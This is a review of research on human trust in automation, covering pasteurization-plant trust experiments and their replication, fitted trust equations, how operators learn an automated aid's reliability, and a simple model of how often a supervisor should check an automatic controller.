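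Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) gives the error sizes for a replication that followed Muir and Moray's design. The constant error was 10% of the target. The erratic error was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%, so at a target of 20 liters per second it averaged about 0.3 liters per second, compared with 2 for the constant error. Even the worst of a hundred erratic errors would usually be only 5 or 6%. Lee and See note that trust tends to follow a system's worst behavior, but that is unlikely to be the explanation here, because the constant error was the larger one.

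With these sizes, the design has no small constant error and no large erratic one, so it does not vary size and variability independently. The comparison would still show that variability lowers trust if the small erratic error reduces trust more than the large constant one, and if making an error larger never raises trust. The difference in size could not then explain the result, and a large erratic error would reduce trust at least as much as the small erratic one, and therefore more than a constant error of its own size.

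It could not show how much size matters, so it doesn't support the "as much as" in Lee and See's sentence. An experimenter would have to test two or three sizes with both types of error to find out. Lee and Moray's four fault sizes don't answer the question either, because each fault combined a constant with random variation, as Moray explained to Raeth and Reising. A 35% fault was therefore both large and erratic, and 35% was only its average.

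### What the replication found

*Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication of Muir and Moray's experiment, and Jieun Lee's thesis describes what appears to be the same study in more detail. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba trained for at least eight sessions and then ran the plant under every combination of three pumps and three displays. Three let the vat run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis. The table gives their average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

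| | Correct display | Display reads 10% high | Display varies at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump exact | 83.8 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| Pump delivers 10% too much | 80.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 |
| Pump varies at random | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.4 |

The pattern for displays matches Lee and See's claim. Trust averaged 83.0 with a correct display, 79.0 with the large constant error and 74.9 with the small erratic one. Only the difference between the correct and erratic displays was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), so the data do not establish that the erratic error lowered trust more than the constant one.

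Trust in the pump itself followed a different order, averaging 80.3 with both the exact pump and the erratic one, but 76.3 with the pump that always delivered too much. None of these differences was significant, but they don't support the idea that a small erratic error harms trust more than a large constant one.

In the original experiment, trust grew with practice over the four runs of a session if the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not if it was erratic. In the replication, trust grew if the pump was exact or erratic, but not if it had a constant error.

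Jieun Lee suggests that the plant's output explains the reversal. Operators pasteurized 90.8% of the milk with the constant pump error and 95.1% with the erratic one, and in interviews they said they cared a great deal about their scores. However, scores correlated only weakly with trust (0.18). Some operators may also have missed the erratic error. Nine of the twelve students knew something was wrong but could not say how the pump errors differed from the display errors. The pump ran at about 20 liters per second, while a picture of the original plant shows 80, so the same 2% fluctuation would have looked only a quarter as large on the screen.

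The two experiments are compatible if erratic errors lower trust when operators notice them, and constant errors lower trust when operators fail to correct for them. This is a guess, since nine people are too few to test it. But the replication does show that Lee and See's claim is less secure than its frequent repetition suggests.

These results get little attention because the replication mainly tested a different finding, about what best predicts trust as it develops. Muir started from a theory of close relationships, in which people first trust a partner because the partner's behavior is predictable, then because the partner seems dependable, and finally out of faith that this will continue. With machines, Muir and Moray found the reverse order, in which faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and colleagues instead found that dependability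 was the best predictor throughout, so FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as a failure.

The new result is not very informative either. Dependability alone accounted for 86 to 92% of the variation in overall trust, depending on the stage of the experiment. But operators were asked how far they could count on the pump to do its job (dependability) and how far they trusted the pump (overall trust), and many people would hear these as the same question.

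The Tsukuba students also left the pump on automatic for 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. Lee and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people have become used to automation since the 1980s, though the students also found manual control hard. Lee and See had earlier proposed that trust has no fixed stages and depends on the information people have. For example, someone who has read what a controller is for but has never seen it work has to rely mostly on faith.

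### How the effect of a fault fades

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the trust ratings from their plant. With Raeth and Reising's figures, slightly rounded, it is:

*T(t) = 0.57 T(t−1) − 0.74 F(t) + 0.30 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)*

Here *T(t)* is trust on trial *t*, on a scale from 1 to 10, and *T(t−1)* is trust on the previous trial. *F* is the size of the fault, coded 0 for no fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for faults of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The published model also includes random noise.

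Suppose performance stays at 70%. Without faults, trust settles at 8.0, where each trial's gains replace what fades. The pump then has a 35% fault for one trial, but the operator keeps performance at 70%. Trust falls by 0.74 × 4, or 3.0 points, to 5.0. On the next trial the pump works again. The equation carries over 57% of the drop, or 1.7 points, but the term for the previous trial's fault adds back 1.2, so trust is only 0.5 points below its old level. After that, the remaining gap shrinks by 43% per trial.

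| Trial | 35% fault for one trial | 15% fault for one trial | 35% fault that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fault begins | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| One trial later | 7.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Two trials later | 7.7 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Three trials later | 7.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |

Engineers call this a first-order process because the present value depends on the past only through the previous step. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials to the model did not improve its fit. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for air traffic management, summarizes the model as one where only the last one or two experiences affect trust. That is roughly right, since only a tenth of the drop in trust remains two trials after a brief fault.

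The equation also fits Muir and Moray's observation that harmless faults lower trust. A 35% fault immediately lowers trust by 3.0 points even if performance doesn't change. Without a fault, performance would have to fall by 48 percentage points to have the same immediate effect.

The model is much less useful for comparing errors of different sizes. Its codes run from 1 to 4 in equal steps, but the fault sizes they represent are unevenly spaced. The model therefore predicts the same 0.74-point drop in trust when faults grow from 15 to 20% as when they grow from 20 to 30%. It cannot show whether people become less sensitive as errors grow.

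When Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for fighter pilots using automated decision aids, they needed a value for complete failure and chose 5, one step above a 35% fault. In their version, a complete failure lowers trust by 3.7 points, only slightly more than the 3.0 points for a 35% fault. They acknowledged that no experimental data supported this choice, but argued that an aid with a 35% error is already essentially worthless to a pilot. John Lee thought a value of 5 would correspond better to a 45% fault. The leveling-off for large errors in their version is therefore an assumption, not evidence about whether drivers trust a cruise control with no brakes less than one with weak brakes.

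### Recovery that stops short

In the equation, trust always returns to its earlier level after a brief fault, but Lee and Moray's operators did not fully regain their trust. Lee and See suggest this may be because people who switch to manual control can no longer see how the automation performs. For example, a pump controller that is switched off gives the operator no evidence that someone has repaired it. By contrast, when an aid highlights possible targets, an operator can ignore its advice and still check its accuracy against the raw image.

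Jieun Lee cites several later driving studies in which trust recovered completely once the automation worked again. In one, by Kraus and colleagues in 2019, a request to take over lowered drivers' trust only immediately afterwards, and trust then continued to rise. These studies do not contradict the earlier one, because a takeover request alerts the driver to the system's limits and is therefore milder than a silent 35% error.

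For a fault that continues, the equation predicts that trust will sink toward 3.8 and stay there as long as performance does not change. In the experiments, trust fell at first and then began to recover while the fault was still present. Lee and See attribute the recovery to operators coming to understand the fault and learning to accommodate it. The equation can reproduce this recovery only indirectly, if performance drops and then improves as the operator learns. It does not represent how regular the fault is, so it predicts the same trust for two faults with the same average size and the same effect on performance, even if the operator can foresee only one of them.

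Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of past trust, performance and faults, and that it may not apply outside the experiment it came from. The model's constants support their criticism, because if performance stays at 90%, the equation predicts a trust rating of 10.3, above the scale's maximum of 10.

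Such a rapid recovery is also hard to reconcile with the effects of early experience. According to Lee and See, automation that starts out unreliable attracts less trust and use even after it improves. Trust stays higher when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and rises. In the equation, less than 2% of a brief fault's effect remains after five good trials, so a bad start should soon stop mattering. The most likely reason it still matters is again that people stop using a system they distrust, so they miss the good trials that would have restored their trust.

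### Distrust of one pump and not another

In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. The EUROCONTROL *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* give the example of a pump with a bad display. Operators lost some trust in the pump's control as well, although the control worked properly. Lee and Moray also found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

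This functional specificity (Lee and See's term) is mostly helpful, because operators who distrusted the whole plant over one faulty pump would give up automation that worked. The exception is when a good function shares a component with a bad one, because people may then monitor and override correct decisions. What counts as one component probably depends on what the operator can see. Drivers who switch on cruise control and lane keeping with a single button may well distrust the steering because the braking is weak, though none of these experiments tested that.

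### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a pump still has to decide whether manual control would be better. Lee and Moray proposed that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in doing the job themselves. People tend to leave the task to the machine when their trust is higher than their self-confidence, and to take over when it is lower.

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) tested this in a series of experiments on the pasteurization plant. A time-series model with trust, self-confidence and a personal bias for each operator accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The model also described operators' behavior in a further experiment with different faults. The biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation. They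 are also a reason for caution about the high percentages, because a model with a separate bias for each operator will fit better than one that has to predict a new operator's behavior.

The same error can therefore have different effects on people with the same trust. Lee and See describe a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, who were more confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In another study they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behavior and performed exactly as well as they did.

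A fault can even make people use automation more. Balfe and colleagues cite pasteurization research in which operators turned to the automatic system when they could no longer manage the plant by hand, for example during faults. Their trust in the system had probably fallen, but presumably less than their self-confidence.

People do not switch back and forth with every change in trust, however. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee that allows for this inertia:

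*preference now = (1 − s) × previous preference + s × new input + noise*

A positive preference means the operator favors automation, and *s* sets how quickly the preference changes. Suppose *s* is 0.3, the new input is trust minus self-confidence, and self-confidence stays at 6. Before the fault, trust is 8.0, so the preference is 2.0. In the one-trial fault from the table above, trust drops to 5.0, below self-confidence, but the preference falls only to 1.1, so the operator leaves the pump on automatic. With the continuing fault, the preference falls to 1.1, 0.3 and then −0.3, and the operator takes over on the third trial. The value of *s* is invented, but the example shows how an operator can distrust a system for a while and keep using it.

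Once operators have taken over, they see less of how the automation performs, so their trust has little chance to recover. Lee and See argue that this feedback can turn small differences between people into large ones. One operator tries the controller, sees it work and comes to trust it, while another with slightly less initial trust stays with manual control throughout. The Tsukuba results resemble this pattern, as three of the operators ran the plant only by hand and three only on automatic.

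The effect of trust also seems to depend on whether the partner is a machine or a person. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared trust in automation with trust in what participants believed was another operator. Trust was related to the decision to hand over the pump in the same way in both cases, but less strongly for the supposed human. Lee and See mention one explanation, that operators may feel ultimately responsible for what a machine does but share the responsibility with a colleague.

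The choice between fully manual and fully automatic control is partly a product of the laboratory. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced signalers in four British rail control centers, where an automated system sets the routes for trains. The signalers rarely switch it off. They block it on one stretch of track, or set a route themselves before the system can, and leave the rest to it. Distrust can therefore take the form of a few extra interventions. Of the aspects of trust that Balfe and colleagues measured, understanding of the system was the strongest, ahead of reliability and competence, which stand out in laboratory studies. Automation on a safety-critical railway has to be highly reliable, so reliability may have varied too little for its effect to show.

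### Trust after every single error

Newer experiments track trust more closely, but most vary how often errors occur rather than how large they are. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, received the aid's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. After every trial, they rated their trust in the aid.

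A wrong suggestion lowered trust more than a correct one raised it. Trust fell further after a wrong suggestion if the participant's final answer was also wrong. There was weaker evidence that it fell further if the participant had been right before seeing the suggestion. A correct suggestion raised trust more if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture.

The aid's errors were all the same size, because it could only point to the wrong picture, but they did different amounts of damage. If damage also affects trust when errors vary in size, a driver who easily makes up for weak brakes should lose less trust than one who has a near miss with the same fault. A constant error might then reduce trust less partly because people can foresee it and partly because they can prevent its consequences.

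Jieun Lee's thesis also includes a driving-simulator experiment that compared failures at a system's limits with malfunctions. Trust was expected to recover after limit failures but not after malfunctions. Lee concluded from the experiments as a whole that users probably pay more attention to whether a failure seriously endangers them than to its type. The tailgating simulation by Correa-Jullian and colleagues (2026) came closer to a graded fault, and trust fell there too. But the car's safety margin was shortened by the same amount in each failure, so the result can't show whether trust would have fallen less if the margin had been only slightly shorter than normal.

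Reliability thresholds have the same limitation, because they reflect how often automation is wrong but not how large the errors are. Lee and See report estimates that trust declines quite rapidly once automation is right less than 90, 70 or 60% of the time, depending on the system.

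## How operators learn when automation will fail

A driver can learn that a cruise control brakes too weakly on steep descents by driving down a few, by reading the manual, by inferring it from the fact that the system can use only part of the car's braking force, or by watching a display of how much braking force the system has left. Learning from experience is the riskiest of these, but it works even for faults the manufacturer doesn't know about.

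In most experiments on learning from experience, participants estimate how often an aid will be right. Learning when it will be wrong is harder, and people who learn this don't always make better decisions.

### Learning from outcomes

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which students sorted ships on a sea map into six types with the help of an automated aid. For each ship, a student chose a type, rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The screen then showed the right answer, and the student moved a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to be right about the next ship. The analysis covered 240 students, who each classified 120 or 160 ships.

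Nobody told the students when the aid's reliability would change. In the first experiment, it was 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships and 75% after that. In the second, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups and stayed at 75% for a third. In the third, it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. The students' estimates of the aid's reliability followed these changes with a lag and never quite reached the actual values. The most recent outcome had a large effect on the estimates.

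A simple model of this kind of learning is the delta rule:

*new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)*

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 0.90 rises to 0.91 after a correct answer and falls to 0.81 after an error. The error has nine times the effect because it was less expected. This may partly explain why Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. As long as the aid is usually right, this can happen even if people have no special sensitivity to bad news.

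Strickland and colleagues compared seven models of learning, and a delta rule with two learning rates did best overall. Under this rule, a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of how often the aid is right. They normally report the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a large difference suggests that the aid has changed. The table applies the rule to someone who starts by expecting the aid to be right 90% of the time. It uses average values from one group in the second experiment (learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a threshold of 30 percentage points).

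| Aid's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| wrong | 87% | 59% | 29 | 87% |
| wrong | 85% | 38% | 47 | 38% |
| right | 85% | 60% | 25 | 85% |
| right | 86% | 74% | 12 | 86% |

One error barely changes the judgment, two in a row cut it by more than half, and a single correct answer restores it. A judgment that starts at 95% changes more easily, because one error is just enough to cross the threshold. Real judgments were less regular than this, and the fitted model includes a good deal of random noise.

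The slow estimate takes about 23 decisions to close half the gap to the aid's true reliability. After 40 decisions, the length of a phase in the second experiment, about 30% of the gap remains, which fits the students' failure to catch up.

The two-rate model fitted best in seven of the eight groups, and one unusual student accounted for the exception. But the best model varied a lot between individuals. For 83% of the students, one model was clearly best. Among these students, the two delta rules together best described 26 to 61%, depending on the group. Another 7 to 47% were best described as not learning at all, especially when reliability dropped only from 90 to 70%. Hardly anyone behaved as if the aid had one fixed reliability and every outcome counted equally. Someone who did, and who had seen 90 correct answers in 100, would lower their estimate by less than one percentage point after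 another error.

The ship task also contained a pattern that the students could have used to foresee errors. The experimenters fixed the number of errors in each set of eight or ten ships. In the third experiment, the aid made exactly one error in each set of ten while it was 90% reliable. If that error fell at random within each set, the chance of a second error straight after the first was about 1%, compared with 10% overall. The students instead expected the aid to do worse after an error. Strickland and colleagues included a model that learns from sequences of outcomes, but it was clearly the best model for almost none of the students. This is understandable, since the pattern was an accident of the design and would have been very hard to spot. In real equipment, whatever caused one error may well cause the next. Still, the result suggests that people don't readily discover when errors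 will come just by watching outcomes.

*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) also tested the effect of recent errors, using a collision alarm in a simulated farm vehicle. The alarm's errors came either throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half. The more recent the errors, the lower people rated the alarm's reliability and their trust in it. An operator's rating of a system at the end of a shift may therefore mostly reflect how it performed in the last hour.

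### Learning while doing other work

Unlike most operators, the students in the ship task had nothing else to do and saw the right answer every time. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking how the automation performs and rely on their earlier judgment of it, because checking takes effort and time they need for other tasks. They also cite a model by Farrell and Lewandowsky in which operators learn not to respond while automation is doing the job, and in which several tasks share the same capacity for learning.

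The delta rule gives a rough idea of how much infrequent checking slows learning, because it changes the estimate only when the operator sees an outcome. At the slow learning rate, an operator who checks one decision in four would need about 90 decisions to close half the gap after a change, compared with 23 for one who checks every decision.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports results consistent with such slow learning. Ninety-six people monitored three automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95%. They looked at the three about equally and caught a similar share of failures on each, so either they did not learn which display was least reliable or they did not act on what they learned. They caught fewer failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked about two and a half times as many of the automation's misses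 as its false alarms. This affects learning because an operator who overlooks a miss counts it as a success.

Small declines in reliability are hard to detect, even for someone who sees every outcome. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75 or 90% reliability, then lost 0, 5 or 10% without notice. People reported more failures when the loss was larger and when they had more trials. For small losses, they were less likely to report anything if the aid had started at 90%.

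Statistically, a decline should be easier to notice in the more reliable aid. An aid that is 90% reliable makes an average of 10 errors in 100 trials, and the count typically varies by about 3 by chance. At 75% reliability, the average is 25 errors and the count typically varies by more than 4. Five extra errors therefore stand out more with the more reliable aid, though they don't stand out much with either. Perhaps people who have seen an aid do well blame its first few extra errors on bad luck.

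Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested what people learn when the reliability of automation changes on a schedule. Each of 24 participants performed a tracking task and managed fuel-like resources while automation corrected abnormal gauge readings. Every ten-minute block contained 16 abnormal readings. The automation always failed to correct two of these for one group and seven for another. For two more groups, the number of failures alternated between two and seven from block to block. Nobody told the participants when they had overlooked a failure.

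The group with constantly reliable automation caught the smallest share of failures. The groups whose automation alternated between high and low reliability caught a larger share, even in the blocks where it was just as reliable. Experiencing the less reliable blocks apparently made them more careful throughout, but didn't teach them that they could safely relax in every second block. However, each group had only six people, and an earlier experiment with nearly the same design, by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, found that people also monitored poorly when reliability was constantly low.

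### Knowing the conditions in which automation errs

The aid in the ship task erred at random, whatever the ship looked like. Strickland and colleagues contrast this with a doctor who knows that an algorithm does badly for patients with certain symptoms. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who call the conditions in which an aid errs its error boundary. In that work, two properties of the boundary affected how well people and aids performed together. One is how simple it is, since "fails in rain" is easier to remember than "fails in light rain at dusk behind a truck". The other is how consistently the aid errs inside it, since a cruise control that brakes weakly every time it rains is easier to learn about than one that does so on one rainy day in three.

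Sometimes operators can tell from the aid's output which side of the boundary they are on. They need to doubt an alarm that often sounds for nothing but never misses a hazard only when it sounds, and one that misses hazards but never sounds for nothing only when it is silent. Sanchez's participants learned this to some extent, as their reliance on the collision alarm came to depend on which kind of error it made and whether it was sounding. Older adults also adapted, but more slowly. People with experience driving farm vehicles relied less on the alarms than people without it, so operators' work experience can matter as well as what they see in the session.

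People learn an aid's reliability faster from being told than from using the aid, but they do not simply adopt the figure they hear. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants heard that an aid was 60, 75 or 90% reliable, although it was always 75% reliable. Those who heard 60 or 75% underestimated its reliability, and those who heard 90% estimated it most accurately. The exaggeration seems to have offset people's tendency to judge imperfect aids too harshly, but overstating reliability is not a method to recommend.

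Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people can use what they know about an aid when it changes from one moment to the next. In their first experiment, 36 students had two seconds to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In separate sessions, they used an aid that was 82% accurate, one that was 50% accurate, or no aid. Each aid had its own avatar. The 50% aid was no better than guessing, yet students answered more slowly with it than with no aid. In the second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order. Reliability then affected performance less, and the correctness of the current suggestion affected it more. Operators may therefore know quite well which conditions are bad and still fail to use that knowledge if the conditions change quickly and they have little time.

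*Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) describes a more realistic experiment, in which air traffic controllers used an automated tool to help them find aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so under "Free Flight", where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned in brief training that the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

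The trained controllers trusted the tool less under Free Flight, which is what Lee and See would call good specificity. But they performed no better overall. They were more likely to report both real conflicts and ones that did not exist. In signal detection terms, they became readier to report a conflict but no better at telling conflicts from safe traffic. That readiness could still be useful in air traffic control, where a missed conflict is far worse than a needless check, but it is different from knowing which of the tool's judgments to doubt.

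The trained controllers also reported being more likely in general to accept the tool's judgments without question, which Masalonis considered mostly appropriate. Untrained controllers who trusted the tool more also questioned it less, but trained controllers showed no such relationship. Perhaps the trained controllers knew where the tool was weak and so felt free to rely on it elsewhere, however much they trusted it overall.

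Knowing about a fault in advance can protect trust as well as lower it. Lee and See cite 1994 research by Victor Riley in which faults that people already knew about did not necessarily reduce their trust. This makes sense if people lose trust mainly when automation surprises them, and it recalls the constant errors in the pump experiments. But whether people should keep relying on a system with a known fault depends on whether they can do anything about the fault when it occurs. In a second paper, *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson studied known weaknesses of this kind and measured where people looked as well as which failures they caught.

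There is also some evidence that accurate beliefs about reliability don't help by themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Merritt and colleagues that measured how much people adjusted their trust and estimates as an aid's reliability changed. The size of these adjustments did not significantly predict how well people did the task or how many of the aid's failures they identified.

### Errors on cases that people find easy

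One reason foresight may not improve decisions is that people judge which tasks are hard for a machine by which are hard for themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, had people search for targets with an imperfect aid. In the first of two experiments, the aid missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both kinds, and the errors could be misses or false alarms. When the aid made mistakes on easy trials, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

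Tasks that are hard for a machine can be quite different from those that are hard for a person. A cruise control with radar may follow a car through fog too thick for the driver to see it, and then fail to respond to a stationary truck in bright sunshine. Operators who see a machine miss an obvious target can therefore be wrong to infer that it will miss a hidden one too, though the inference is natural because a human colleague probably would.

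Errors on easy cases also distort what operators learn. Without outside feedback, operators can recognize an error only by working out the right answer themselves, which they are most likely to do on easy cases. They will therefore overlook many errors by an aid that fails mostly on cases people find hard, and will overrate it. They will notice nearly every error by an equally reliable aid that fails on easy cases, and may conclude that it is useless.

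Whether foreseeing an aid's errors helps the operator also depends on how far the same cases are hard for both. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of one half of cases and 65% of the other half, and the operator knows which half is which. The table compares two hypothetical operators with the same average performance. Operator P does equally well on both halves, while operator Q does worse on the half that is harder for the aid.

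| | Aid's strong half | Aid's weak half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| P, without the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Q, without the aid | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| P, ignoring the aid in its weak half | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Q, ignoring the aid in its weak half | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |

P gains five points by acting on the warning, but Q loses two and a half and would do better to follow the aid everywhere, even where it is known to be weak. A clever operator could do better still by weighing the aid's advice against their own view instead of choosing one, but Q would gain less from this than P.

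Masalonis's controllers may have been more like Q. An aircraft that leaves its flight plan is presumably harder for both the controller and the software to predict. If so, the training gave the controllers accurate information about when the tool would be weak, but no better way to find the conflicts.

### Showing how confident the system is

With a live indication of the automation's confidence, operators don't have to remember the conditions in which it fails. The best evidence that such an indication can improve decisions comes from pilots dealing with ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a pilot who confuses the two may make things worse.

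*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an early experiment on aids for pilots dealing with icing. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, one had a display of the icing condition, and one had a display of instructions. Accurate information from either aid helped, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the instruction display or if the icing condition was unfamiliar.

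McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether pilots could avoid this harm if they knew how much to trust the aid at each moment. The aid used a neural network to detect icing and help pilots handle it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cabin. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated measure of the aid's confidence in its judgment.

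Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Unlike the training in Masalonis's experiment, this information changed what happened to the aircraft as well as what people thought of the aid.

The reversals suggest why. If pilots know only that an aid is, say, 80% reliable, they are left unsure whether to wait or try something else when the aircraft responds badly. Low confidence from the aid at that point gives them a reason to suspect its diagnosis, and in icing there is a definite alternative to try. These pilots were more like P in the table above, because the aircraft's behavior gave them evidence that did not depend on the aid. McGuirl and Sarter tested experienced instructors, who may be unusually good at using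 such evidence. The result also depends on the aid's confidence being justified. An aid that showed high confidence in a wrong diagnosis about ice on the tail would presumably do as much harm as the one in the earlier experiment.

### Showing how the system reached its advice

Another approach is to show operators the aid's working so they can check each recommendation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot it, how much each of these mattered for the mission, and hazards such as thunderstorms along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle, and it was correct on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others.

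All participants saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles. Half also saw which hazards it had included and how much each had raised or lowered a score. Everyone knew that the aid could go wrong by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect.

These errors varied in severity. If a storm added 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey and the aid allowed for only 10, the score was wrong but the recommendation might still be right. A larger error, or one on a more important score, could change the recommendation. Participants therefore had to decide whether the information was accurate as well as which vehicle to send. Gegoff and colleagues counted a correct recommendation as a hit only if the participant accepted it and correctly judged whether the information was accurate.

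Seeing the aid's working raised the hit rate from 88 to 94%. It helped most with the less reliable aid, where the hit rate was otherwise well below that of people using the more reliable one. With the working visible, people also made correct decisions faster (13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0) and rated their workload slightly lower, but they did not trust the aid more. Trust depended only on reliability, averaging 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one. Masalonis's training had the opposite result, changing trust without improving overall performance. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

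Showing the working helped people accept correct recommendations, but it did not help with the more urgent task of rejecting wrong ones. With the reliable aid, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they could see the working and 67% when they could not. People who could see the less reliable aid's working rejected more, at 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the reliable aid scrutinized the additional information less closely.

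That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A 90% reliable aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 of the 120 missions, and on some of those the recommended vehicle was still the right one, so each person's rejection rate is based on only a few cases. Transparency also did not significantly change the effect of reliability on rejections (*p* = 0.12). Eye tracking, which Gegoff and colleagues propose for future work, could show whether people looked at the missing hazard and failed to understand it, or never looked.

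## How operators divide attention between automation and other tasks

Most people who supervise automation have other work to do at the same time. An air traffic controller who checks whether an aid has missed a conflict can't spend those seconds talking to pilots. But an error that nobody notices goes on doing harm. The best balance between checking and other work depends on how often the automation fails, how large its errors are and how well the operator can foresee them.

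### How often to look

A simplified model shows how each of these factors matters. Suppose an automatic controller fails silently at random moments, λ times a minute on average. Each failure does *c* units of harm per minute until the operator checks the controller and fixes the problem. Each check also does *k* units of harm because it takes the operator away from other work.

An operator who looks every *T* minutes pays *k/T* per minute for looking. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so it lasts *T*/2 minutes on average and does *cT*/2 units of harm. With λ failures a minute, the total is:

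*cost per minute = k/T + λcT/2*

Frequent looks make *k/T* large, and rare looks make *λcT/2* large. The total is lowest when a slightly shorter interval would cost as much in extra looks as it saved in harm. This happens when *k/T²* equals *λc/2*, so the best interval is:

*T = √(2k/λc)*

If *k* = 1, *c* = 10 and λ = 0.05, or one failure every 20 minutes, the operator should look every 2 minutes. The total loss is then 1 unit a minute, half from looking and half from the harm failures do. If each error does a quarter as much harm, the best interval is 4 minutes. An operator who rarely checks a system with small errors may therefore be using their time well.

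The errors may instead be as harmful as before but all fall in a quarter of the time that the operator knows in advance, such as the first 15 minutes of each hour, when a plant changes to a new batch. Failures are then four times as frequent in that quarter, so λ is 0.2 and the best interval between looks is 1 minute. The operator needn't look at all for the rest of the hour. The total loss is 2 units a minute in the risky quarter and zero outside it, which averages 0.5. Knowing when failures can occur therefore halves the total loss, as would making each error a quarter as harmful.

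The model assumes that harm builds up steadily, that every look carries the same penalty, that two failures rarely occur between consecutive looks, and that the operator knows all the rates. These assumptions suit a leaking tank better than weak brakes, because nearly all the harm from weak brakes comes at the moment of impact.

It also assumes that one look is enough to reveal any failure, which is doubtful for small errors. If an operator has only an even chance of noticing the error at each look, the error lasts 1.5*T* on average instead of 0.5*T*, and the best interval for the less harmful errors falls from 4 minutes to about 2.3. A small error that is hard to see may therefore need nearly as much watching as a large, obvious one.

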